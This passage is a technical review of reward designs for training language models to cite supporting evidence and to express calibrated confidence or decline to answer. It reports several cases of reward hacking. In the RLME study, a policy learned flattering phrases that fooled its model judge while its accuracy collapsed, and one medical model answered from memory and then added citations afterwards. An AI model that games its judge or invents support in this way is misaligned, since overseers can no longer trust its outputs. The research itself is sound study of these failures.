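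As with WebGPT, choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning alone. Combining the two lowered the score on Natural Questions by 5 points and raised it on ELI5. The tests covered only 115 and 121 questions, with margins of error of about 6 to 8 points, so the loss could easily be chance. Menick and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so sampling 64 of them helps less, and this run had used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

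The best score on Natural Questions came close to the 83.5% that judges gave to the dataset's own answers and supporting paragraphs. Reaching it took a lot of computation because the system had to write and score 64 answers to every question, whereas reinforcement learning adds no computation after training.

### Declining when the score is low

GopherCite always wrote an answer, but Menick and colleagues could replace it with "I don't know" whenever the answer's reward fell below a fixed threshold. When they set the threshold so that the system attempted about 70% of questions, the share of attempted answers that were plausible and supported rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. Using the reward to decide which questions to decline worked better than using the probability that the policy gave to its answer.

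The threshold that produces these gains also removes some good answers. If the system attempted all of 100 Natural Questions items, it would give 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it attempted only 70, it would give 63 good and 7 bad, so the threshold removes 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. The trade-off is better on ELI5, where the threshold removes 11 good answers and 19 bad ones.

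The threshold is a filter applied after training, so the policy itself did not learn when to decline. The filter also depends on a reward model trained to recognise support, so it can't be expected to catch an answer that is well supported but false.

### Supported but false

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by their quotations. Other judges, who saw the dataset's reference answers instead of the quotations, rated only 22% of the same answers truthful. At least 37% of the answers were therefore judged plausible and supported but not truthful.

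On TruthfulQA, Gopher without this training gave answers that were both truthful and informative 21% of the time, compared with 22% for GopherCite. The share of truthful answers, whether or not they were informative, fell from 31% to 22%. TruthfulQA counts "I don't know" as truthful, but GopherCite hardly ever said it because Menick and colleagues ran this test without the threshold.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations were real and, in a sense, supported the answers.

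The instructions had tried to prevent this by telling judges to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The judges' comments suggest that they noticed such claims were not literally true. Menick and colleagues say that the training data had not covered such cases, but they also see a deeper problem with requiring the model to quote a page. If no page says that Red Bull does not give people wings, the model has nothing to cite for the true answer. It correctly rejected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because it could quote an article debunking it. Many other true statements, such as "No US president was ever an AI researcher", have no short quotation to support them.

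WebGPT did better on the same test. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, ahead of every version of GPT-3 in the comparison. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering of results and their instructions to prefer reliable sources. Their judges could also accept common knowledge as support, so a true answer did not always need a supporting page. WebGPT could search repeatedly and combine several quotations, while GopherCite passed the question straight to Google and used one quotation per answer. GopherCite's judges were also told to assume that the source was correct.

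Nobody has tested these differences separately, and the two systems started from different models. WebGPT still relied on some bad sources, and it answered one question by stating that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

Rewarding a model for answers that a quotation supports makes it more truthful only when the sources are reliable, the model takes their words in the intended sense, and the quotation fairly represents the rest of the evidence. GopherCite's reward did not directly measure any of these conditions. It also did not measure whether the quotation was the model's real reason for its answer.

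### Narrower questions for the judges

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) extended GopherCite's method to conversation with Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot from DeepMind. Judges first said whether the chatbot should search the internet. For each reply that came with evidence, they then judged whether it was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. For replies without evidence, they said whether a quotation could have supported them. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, judges found the answer both plausible and supported 78% of the time.

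Glaese and colleagues also had people rate GopherCite again on its 121 ELI5 questions, using the original procedure. The score was 59%, compared with 67% in the original study. The difference could be due to chance, but it is as large as many of the improvements these studies report.

Sparrow also had 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice, and judges considered them one at a time. This made judges more consistent on rules about harm. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for specific rules and 0.37 for one general rule against harmful statements. Sparrow kept breaking the rule on medical advice, and Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because it often found convincing search results to back its replies.

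Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked people to judge parts of an answer separately. People read the source passages and marked which parts of an answer were irrelevant, which were wrong or could not be verified from the passages, and what was missing. A separate reward model learned each kind of error. The one for factual errors gave each sentence $j$ a score $f_j$ of +1 or −1, and PPO received it at the end of that sentence:

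$$r_t=\begin{cases}0.5\,f_j & \text{if token } t \text{ ends sentence } j\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The full reward also adds the scores for relevance and completeness and subtracts the KL penalty. Suppose an answer reads "The tower opened in 1889. Victor Hugo designed it", and the passages support only the opening date. The first sentence gets a reward of 0.5 and the second gets -0.5, so the policy learns which sentence to change. A single preference score for the whole answer would not show which sentence was unsupported.

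Wu and colleagues tested this on T5-large, a small language model. The factual reward model found no error in 75% of sentences after fine-tuning, 78% after ordinary preference training and 82% after training with the separate rewards. The same reward model had also guided the training, but human judges ranked the methods in the same order. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing whole answers. The error labels were also easier for the reward models to learn. The model for overall preference picked the right answer in only 57% of pairs, while the one for completeness did so in 71%.

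The three rewards conflicted. With less weight on relevance, answers became longer and drew more on the passages, and the share of sentences without a factual error rose to 86%. With no reward for relevance, the model copied large parts of the passages. A model rewarded only for support could therefore easily score well with answers that readers don't want.

### Why the work passed to machines

All of these methods needed new human labels each time the policy changed. Menick and colleagues repeated the cycle of sampling, rating and retraining four times for short answers and two more times for long ones. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8%. Doubling the 16,000 comparisons they trained on would have taken about 2,700 more hours of work.

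Wu and colleagues ended by asking whether a model such as GPT-4 could give the sentence-level feedback in place of human judges. Developers have since largely turned to support checkers, automatic systems that judge whether a passage supports a sentence. A checker can score every sentence of every sampled answer during training, which no team of contractors could do.

Researchers who only want to measure support have made the same change, and now use people mainly to check a sample of the model's judgements. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations, used a language model as the judge because the study needed many labels for each model's own output. On 100 of those judgements, the language model agreed with people almost as well as the people agreed with each other. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched one annotator on 90%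 of claims and another on 95%.

Agreement was lower for research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model judge and expert researchers agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and in 85% of the disagreements the model accepted a claim the expert did not. These studies used model verdicts only to evaluate answers. A policy trained on such verdicts would earn reward for claims the judge wrongly accepts.

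## Can an automatic check of support replace the human judge?

To replace the human judge, researchers have used entailment models, string matching, language-model judges and the policy's own probabilities.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first. Given "The tower opened to the public in May 1889" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in the 1880s", it should return a number close to 1. String matching checks whether the reply contains a known answer, such as "1889". It is easy to run and its results are hard to dispute, but someone must write down the answer beforehand, and a match doesn't show whether the page supports it.

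*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses a language-model judge to check several things at once, including whether the cited text supports the key claims. The judge is a different model from the models being trained. The last approach needs no separate judge. It removes a page from the prompt and measures how much less probable the answer becomes.

### How often checkers agree with people

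How often people agree with each other limits how closely an automatic check can be expected to match a human judge, and people agree less often than one might expect. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, two people who labelled the same 49 claims agreed on 87.8% of them. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well, but Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one of the two on only 80.4% of claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that this same annotator had accepted, probably because it applied the study's rule against overstatement more strictly.

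A checker that agrees with human judges 90% of the time still gives a noisy reward. Suppose that 90 of a policy's 100 claims are supported, and that the checker misjudges 10% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones. It rejects 9 supported claims and 9 unsupported ones, so half of its penalties fall on supported claims. Random mistakes of this kind slow training but tend to average out, whereas a policy can learn to exploit systematic ones.

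*RLSeek* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors of unsupported text made mistakes mainly when their written reasoning never quoted the source. Training a detector to quote the relevant passage at each step improved its results.

### Rewarding entailment in summaries

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model as the only judge in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They worked with XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains details missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates these summaries learns to add unsupported details.

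They started from a summariser of 11 billion parameters and gave each summary $y$ of an article $x$ this reward:

$$(1-a)\,\log P(\text{entailed}) \;-\; a\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

The first term comes from the entailment model and the second is the usual KL penalty. Dividing by $1-a$ gives the standard objective with $r=\log P$ and $b=a/(1-a)$, so the best policy multiplies each summary's starting probability by $P^{1/b}$. This factor is $P^9$ when $a=0.1$ and $P^4$ when $a=0.2$. If two summaries start out equally likely and have entailment probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first becomes about 200 times as likely as the second under the lighter penalty ($a=0.1$) and about 10 times as likely under the heavier one ($a=0.2$).

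Human raters then read 100 summaries from each model, three raters to a summary, and said whether the article supported everything in it.

| Training | Entailment model accepts | People accept |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the BBC summaries | 63.9% | 27.3% |
| Imitation, unsupported examples removed | 74.5% | 31.3% |
| Entailment reward, heavier penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% |
| Entailment reward, lighter penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% |

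Both columns rise by about 30 points from the first row to the last, so the gain was real. People also found the summaries more concise and better at picking out the main point. But in the last row the checker flagged only about 5% of the summaries, while people flagged 43%, so the checker could provide little further training signal.

Part of that gap arises because the raters had to answer "no" for any slight deviation, and all three agreed on only 60% of summaries. The rest seems to come from a kind of error that the entailment model misses. A majority of raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the best model, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary correctly called a man an ambassador, but the article never mentioned that he was one. The entailment model had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that its judgments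 relied on facts memorized in training as well as on the article. If so, it is least reliable when an addition is true but missing from the article.

They also compared training on their reward with training on human preferences, using summaries of Reddit posts. The entailment model accepted 99.4% of summaries from their policy and 94.6% from an earlier system that OpenAI researchers had trained on people's comparisons. A model trained only by imitation reached 94.1%. The comparison favours their policy because it was trained on the same entailment model, but a different automatic measure, based on questions and answers, ranked the two systems in the same order.

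### Rewarding citations

A one-sentence summary needs only one verdict. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, moved to longer answers with a citation after each sentence, and scored three things:

- each key fact from a known list earns +0.2 if the answer contains it and −0.2 if not;
- each sentence earns +0.2 if its cited passages entail it and −0.2 if not;
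- each citation earns +0.2 if it helps to support its sentence and −0.2 if not.

Suppose the known fact is "1889" and the answer reads "The tower opened in 1889. Victor Hugo designed it." Each sentence is followed by a citation, but only the first sentence is supported. The answer gets 0.2 for the fact, 0.4 for the first sentence and its citation, and −0.4 for the second, for a total of 0.2. Without the second sentence, the total would be 0.6. As in Wu and colleagues' work with human labels, PPO receives each score at the place in the text it applies to.

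Huang and colleagues first trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate answers from ChatGPT, because the untrained model hardly ever cited anything. They then trained it on its own best-scoring samples, and finally with PPO. On the explanatory questions of ELI5, the share of sentences supported by their citations rose from 49.7% to 60.9%, and the share of useful citations rose from 45.7% to 60.2%. Without the middle step, the shares were only 51.3% and 51.1%. When both steps used the same scores combined into one total at the end of the answer, the shares were 55.6% and 50.6%.

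They also trained models with parts of the reward removed. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, a model trained with all three scores supported 77.7% of its sentences and found 40.2% of the key facts. A model trained with only the score for key facts supported 49.5% of its sentences and found barely more of the key facts, 41.3%. On QAMPARI, where the answer is a list of names, training on citations alone lowered the share of key facts found from 17.5% to 12.6%.

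The entailment model that gave the rewards also scored the test answers, so some of the improvement may be a better fit to how that model scores. Huang and colleagues read 30 of the final answers themselves and found that 63% of the citation errors were misreadings of the cited passage. On expert questions that the model had not trained on, training raised the share of supported sentences from 51.3% to 66.1% but barely changed the share of claims that were true, which was 83.5% before and 83.8% after.

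### Trust-Align and its score

Neither of these rewards covers the case where the passages do not contain the answer. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) covers this case with a measure called Trust-Score and a set of preference pairs called Trust-Align.

Trust-Score is the average of three numbers from 0 to 100. Each is built from F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's positive decisions that were right with the share of true cases it caught:

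$$\text{Trust-Score}=\tfrac13\big(F_{\text{refusal}}+F_{\text{answer}}+F_{\text{citation}}\big)$$

The refusal part measures whether the model answers the answerable questions and declines the rest. The answer part counts only correct facts that the supplied documents contain. If the full answer has four facts and the documents contain two, a model that gives those two gets full marks, and one that adds the others from memory gets no extra credit. An entailment model scores the citation part. It also determines which questions are answerable by checking whether the documents support at least one of the known facts.

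To make the preference pairs, Song and colleagues collected about 10,000 questions and combined them with relevant and irrelevant documents into some 70,000 prompts. They let a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B answer them all. About 41,000 of its answers had at least one of five faults:

- missing or wrong facts;
- an answer where the documents had none;
- a refusal where they did have one;
- redundant citations;
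- citations that failed to support the sentence.

Song and colleagues ranked the faulty answers by severity and used the worst half as the rejected answers in preference pairs. Each preferred answer was either written by GPT-4 from the known facts and their citations or a fixed refusal. No human compared any answers. Training with DPO on the resulting 19,000 pairs beat the strongest competing methods in 26 of 27 combinations of model and test. With LLaMA-3-8B, it beat FRONT, an earlier method for training models to cite, by 12.6 points on ASQA, 36.0 on QAMPARI and 17.7 on ELI5.

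### Ground-GRPO

In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the previous one, asked whether a model could learn the same behaviour from its own attempts. Their method, Ground-GRPO, samples eight answers to each question and scores them with string matching and an entailment model.

The first stage uses 300 questions, all answerable. An answer earns up to 2.0 for correct formatting, with the reasoning and the final answer each inside its own markers. Failing that, it can earn at most 1.0 and gets no credit for content. A statement that contains the known answer adds 0.5. A citation that supports the statement adds another 0.5, and one that doesn't takes 0.5 away. A well-formatted answer with one statement therefore earns:

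| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, with a supporting citation | 3.0 |
| Correct, with no citation | 2.5 |
| Correct, with a wrong citation | 2.0 |
| Wrong | 2.0 |

A bad citation thus cancels the whole benefit of a correct statement, but it doesn't change the score of a wrong one, because only correct statements are scored on their citations.

The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable from the documents, and adds a refusal reward. A program computes the similarity $s$, between 0 and 1, of the reply to a standard refusal sentence and counts the reply as a refusal if $s$ is above 0.85.

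| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Documents contain the answer | 0 | 0.5, plus the first-stage rewards |
| Documents do not contain it | $s$, up to 1 | 0 |

Under this scheme, whether a model should attempt an answer or refuse depends on the probability $q$ that the documents contain the answer. Apart from formatting, a perfect refusal earns $1-q$ on average. An attempt earns $1.5q$ if the model can always find and cite an answer that is there, so attempting earns a higher reward than refusing once $q$ exceeds 40%. A model that would get the answer wrong still earns 0.5 for trying when the documents contain the answer, or $0.5q$ on average, so its threshold is 67%.

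Sim and colleagues trained three pairs of models, each with an instruct model that answers immediately and a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning first. Averaged over ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5, Trust-Score rose by 11.5 points for the reasoning models and 7.0 for the instruct models. The instruct models improved mainly in their citations, while the reasoning models improved in all three parts of the score, most of all in deciding when to refuse. Using both stages gave better results than using only the second in seven of nine cases.

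The results reported by Sim and colleagues include clear failures, although they describe the gains as consistent. Qwen3-4B in instruct mode fell from 58.2 to 55.5 on ASQA, mostly because its answers became less correct. The instruct version of Llama-3.1 went from answering 1–4% of questions to answering all of them, though the documents contain an answer for only 64% of the questions in ASQA, 30% in QAMPARI and 21% in ELI5. Its refusal score on ASQA after training was 39.15, the same score a program would get by always answering.

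The probable cause is that a first stage with only answerable questions teaches a model to answer every time, which leaves GRPO no refusals to reward in the second stage. The penalty for bad citations matters too. When Sim and colleagues removed it, both Qwen models they tested answered nearly every question.

For the instruct models they could compare this directly with training on the Trust-Align data, first by imitation and then by DPO. These are the Trust-Scores:

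| Model | Training | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ground-GRPO | 55.5 | 14.9 | 25.6 |
| | Trust-Align | 64.9 | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| | Trust-Align, then Ground-GRPO | 64.2 | 50.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ground-GRPO | 68.8 | 44.0 | 54.7 |
| | Trust-Align | 68.4 | 60.0 | 40.8 |
| | Trust-Align, then Ground-GRPO | 68.5 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ground-GRPO | 54.5 | 14.6 | 24.4 |
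| | Trust-Align | 65.5 | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| | Trust-Align, then Ground-GRPO | 60.0 | 47.4 | 45.0 |

Training on preference pairs gives better results almost everywhere except with Qwen3-8B. The comparison was uneven, with about 27,000 Trust-Align examples against 3,300 questions, and the Trust-Align answers came from GPT-4, a much stronger model. The table suggests that a small instruct model needs good examples before a reward can help it. Reversing the order, with Ground-GRPO first, gave scores about 15% lower.

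Adding Ground-GRPO afterwards helped the Qwen models on ELI5 but hurt all three models on QAMPARI. Sim and colleagues blame the string match, which fails on an extra punctuation mark. They also blame a strict reward, which may have taught the models to list only one or two safe names when the documents contained more. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) argues that exact matching does not work for long answers, because they have no single correct wording. Its reward instead checks an answer for key facts and compares those facts across several sources.

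### Asking a model whether the answer is right

A language-model judge needs no list of known answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) uses a simple version of this idea. After the policy answers a question, a second model reads the question, the answer and a general query such as "Is the answer correct?". The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the second model gives to "Yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of about −0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. A developer can add more queries, each with its own weight.

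Rentschler and Roberts tested this method, RLME, on school mathematics, where they could check the results. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, served as both the policy and its own judge. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, at almost the same rate as that of a model trained on the true answers. They also report that RLME made models more faithful to a supplied text.

When the mathematics run continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had found phrases that made the judge accept its answers, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models didn't help, because the policy found patterns that most of them accepted. Giving the judge the correct answer on 10% of the questions did keep accuracy stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. A check of support could similarly mix in a small share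 of claims that people had already labelled, which would leave the human judge with far fewer claims to judge.

### Paying for accuracy only when the evidence holds

In medicine, a correct answer with false support can do harm. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends the right heart drug but claims the drug cut events by 38%, when the cited trial found 14%. A doctor who believed the 38% figure might watch the patient less closely.

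They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources, list its evidence with citations and then answer. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation or an unsupportive one also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. The model was answering from memory and adding references afterwards. Huang and colleagues had seen their model's citations deteriorate in the same way when they rewarded only the key facts.

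The remedy was to make the accuracy reward conditional:

$$R = r_{\text{acc}}\cdot \mathbf 1[r_{\text{faith}}>0] \;+\; \lambda_1 r_{\text{faith}} \;+\; \lambda_2 r_{\text{valid}} \;+\; \lambda_3 r_{\text{concise}}$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An entailment model scores each claim against the sources that the claim cites. If every claim clears a minimum score, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is the average of the scores. If any claim fails, $r_{\text{faith}}$ is a fixed negative number and a correct answer earns nothing for being correct. For example, with claims at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 and a minimum of 0.5, the answer fails even though the average is 0.68. The last two terms reward relevant searches and penalise too many searches, because a model that cites many sources for each claim has more chances to pass the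 entailment check.

With the full reward, the share of unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%, no worse than before. A different model, GPT-5.5, made these counts, so the result does not depend on the checker used in training. The result also rests partly on human judgment. Physicians had listed the evidence that a good answer to each of 800 questions should contain, and the answers' overlap with these lists rose from 58.7 to 82.6 out of 100, though GPT-5.5 did the matching.

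### Comparing the answer with and without the page

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, avoid asking any judge about support. They compute how probable the policy finds its own answer $y$ with all the documents $D$ in the prompt, then remove the supporting documents one at a time and take the largest drop:

$$E(y)=\log \pi(y\mid x, D)\;-\;\min_{d}\,\log \pi(y\mid x, D\setminus d)$$

The reward is $E(y)$ divided by the square root of the answer's length in tokens, or zero if $E(y)$ falls below a threshold. Suppose the policy gives "1889" a probability of 0.95 with the page about the Eiffel Tower and 0.90 without it. $E$ is about 0.05, because the policy could already produce the date without the page. For an obscure fact with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, $E$ is about 4.6. The reward is therefore largest for questions where the page made a difference.

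A model can also rely heavily on a false page, so Tan and colleagues rescale the reward to run from 0 to 1 within each group of sampled answers and multiply it by 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. As a side effect, if the model knows a fact so well that no answer in the group clears the threshold, even correct answers get a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

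The PRGB test uses placeholders so that models can't answer from memory. On it, models trained with the likelihood reward beat their counterparts by more than 3 points in every comparison. The method needs no support checker, but it still depends on earlier human work, because the training data must mark which documents support the answer and, for the combined reward, include the answer itself.

### Leading models

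The models in these experiments are small, and companies publish much less about how they train their best models. Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that combines checkable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model also learns from evaluating its own outputs. The company's page on Kimi K2 gives writing research reports as a typical task with no checkable answer. A rubric can include whether sources support the output, but it isn't clear from the name alone how much of the reward depends on this. The summary of the successor's report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), emphasises joint training on text and images. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot had disclosed neither Kimi K3's training data nor its methods when the model came out.

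Outsiders can still test the finished models. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that calls for a long answer. Automatic judges first disqualify any response that doesn't do what the user asked, so a model can't score well with a safe but useless reply. They then decide whether the document supports the whole response. The benchmark combines several judge models to reduce the bias of any one, and its developers chose the judges' instructions by testing them on separate examples.

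*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that the first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges on 1,719 examples, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash led the early results with 83.6%. The second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same prompts but uses newer models as judges. A model's scores on the two versions may therefore differ only because the judges changed.

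## How can a reward teach a model to state its confidence or decline to answer?

A reward for honesty about uncertainty has to be higher for declining than for answering when the model can't answer a question, and higher for answering otherwise. GopherCite used a threshold, applied outside the policy after training, to decide when to decline. To train the policy itself to make this choice, a developer has to set the rewards for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know".

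### Why guessing pays

The usual reward for checkable questions is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then scores $p$ on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing gets a higher average reward however small $p$ is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model with no information about someone's birthday still has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the right day. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

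When only correct answers earn a reward, GRPO discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a hard question, and one is a lucky guess, six are wrong guesses and one is "I don't know". The lucky guess gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the other seven answers gets −0.38.

Kalai and colleagues trace the guesses back to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of them wrong if 20% of those in the text appear only once. Later training could teach it to decline, but the tests on which developers compete mostly reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might still score it below a partly invented answer.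 Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive, because such tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for mistakes. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

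$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 50% makes a mistake cost 1 point, 75% makes it cost 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% makes it cost 9.

They meant this mainly for marking tests, with the threshold stated in each question's instructions. Without a stated threshold, the marking scheme determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. Ideally the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the user.

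In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much milder scheme for short questions. A right answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model had more than a 10% chance of being right. Subtracting 0.1 from each reward and dividing by 0.9 gives 1, 0 and −1/9, which is the rule above with $t$ = 10%. GRPO compares answers only within a group, so it treats the two versions identically.

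On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers still fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. This drop is expected, because only about 3.7% of the model's guesses were right before training, so a refusal earned about 2.7 times as much as an average guess. On TriviaQA, where the model was right more often before training, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Some wrong answers are expected to remain, because a guess with a 20% chance of being right still earns more on average than a refusal under this reward.

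Models also quickly learn to decline. In a second model, MiMo-7B, wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped within the first 40 training steps, and accuracy began to rise only after that.

### Rewarding a stated percentage

A fixed threshold suits one tolerance for error. A model that says "1889, 60% sure" lets each reader apply their own, provided the 60% is honest. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward honesty with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

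$$R = z-(q-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that a 1950 paper introduced for weather forecasts. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 100% confidence earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 on average, while claiming 60% earns 0.36. For any answer, the model therefore does best by stating the answer's true chance of being right, $p$. Doing so earns $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

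Unlike PPO-C, RLCR needs to know the correct answers, but in return it pays for confidence only when they bear it out.

Damani and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two different paragraphs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions with eight paragraphs each, using GRPO with no KL penalty. A third of the questions came with both necessary paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had to detect missing information. For each question, it wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence.

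They then tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. As before, 0.5 in the ranking column means confidence is uninformative.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
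| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A model that always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error of 0.37 if it is right 63% of the time, and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. The errors in the second row therefore suggest a model that is nearly certain of every answer. RLCR lowered confidence overall and also made right answers easier to tell from wrong ones.

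The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error rose only to 0.09 when they stopped it from writing the analysis.

The advantage was smaller on mathematics. RLCR cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a separate confidence model did equally well and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large. When asked the same question several times, the RLCR model sometimes gave contradictory answers, each with high confidence.

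### From thresholds to a scoring rule

The Brier score can be derived from the penalty for mistakes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained with the penalty directly. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold $t$ at random, stated it in the prompt and deducted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The model's refusals hardly changed with the stated threshold, and it declined too often even at $t=0$, where wrong answers aren't penalized. The size of the penalties may have been part of the problem, since a threshold of 99% means losing 99 points for a single mistake.

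They then asked for a confidence $q$ instead and worked out what it would earn at every threshold. To keep the rewards bounded, they set them at 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $2t-1$ for declining, which still favours answering exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. An answer with confidence $q$ counts as given at thresholds up to $q$ and as withheld above that. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

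$$\int_0^q 1\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt = 2q-q^2 = 1-(1-q)^2$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$\int_0^q(-1)\,dt+\int_q^1(2t-1)\,dt = -q^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. So rewarding a model with the Brier score is the same as rewarding its decisions to answer or decline for a population of users in which every tolerance for error is equally common. A developer who expects mostly cautious users can give more weight to high thresholds and get a different proper scoring rule.

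Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics this way. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improved when the model could withhold answers, on a logarithmic scale averaged over the thresholds. On a hard competition set the gain was 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. This measure compares each model only with itself, so the small model was better at separating its own right answers from its wrong ones, but it did not necessarily solve more problems. The value model in PPO, which learns to predict the reward, also gave a strong estimate of confidence without extra training.

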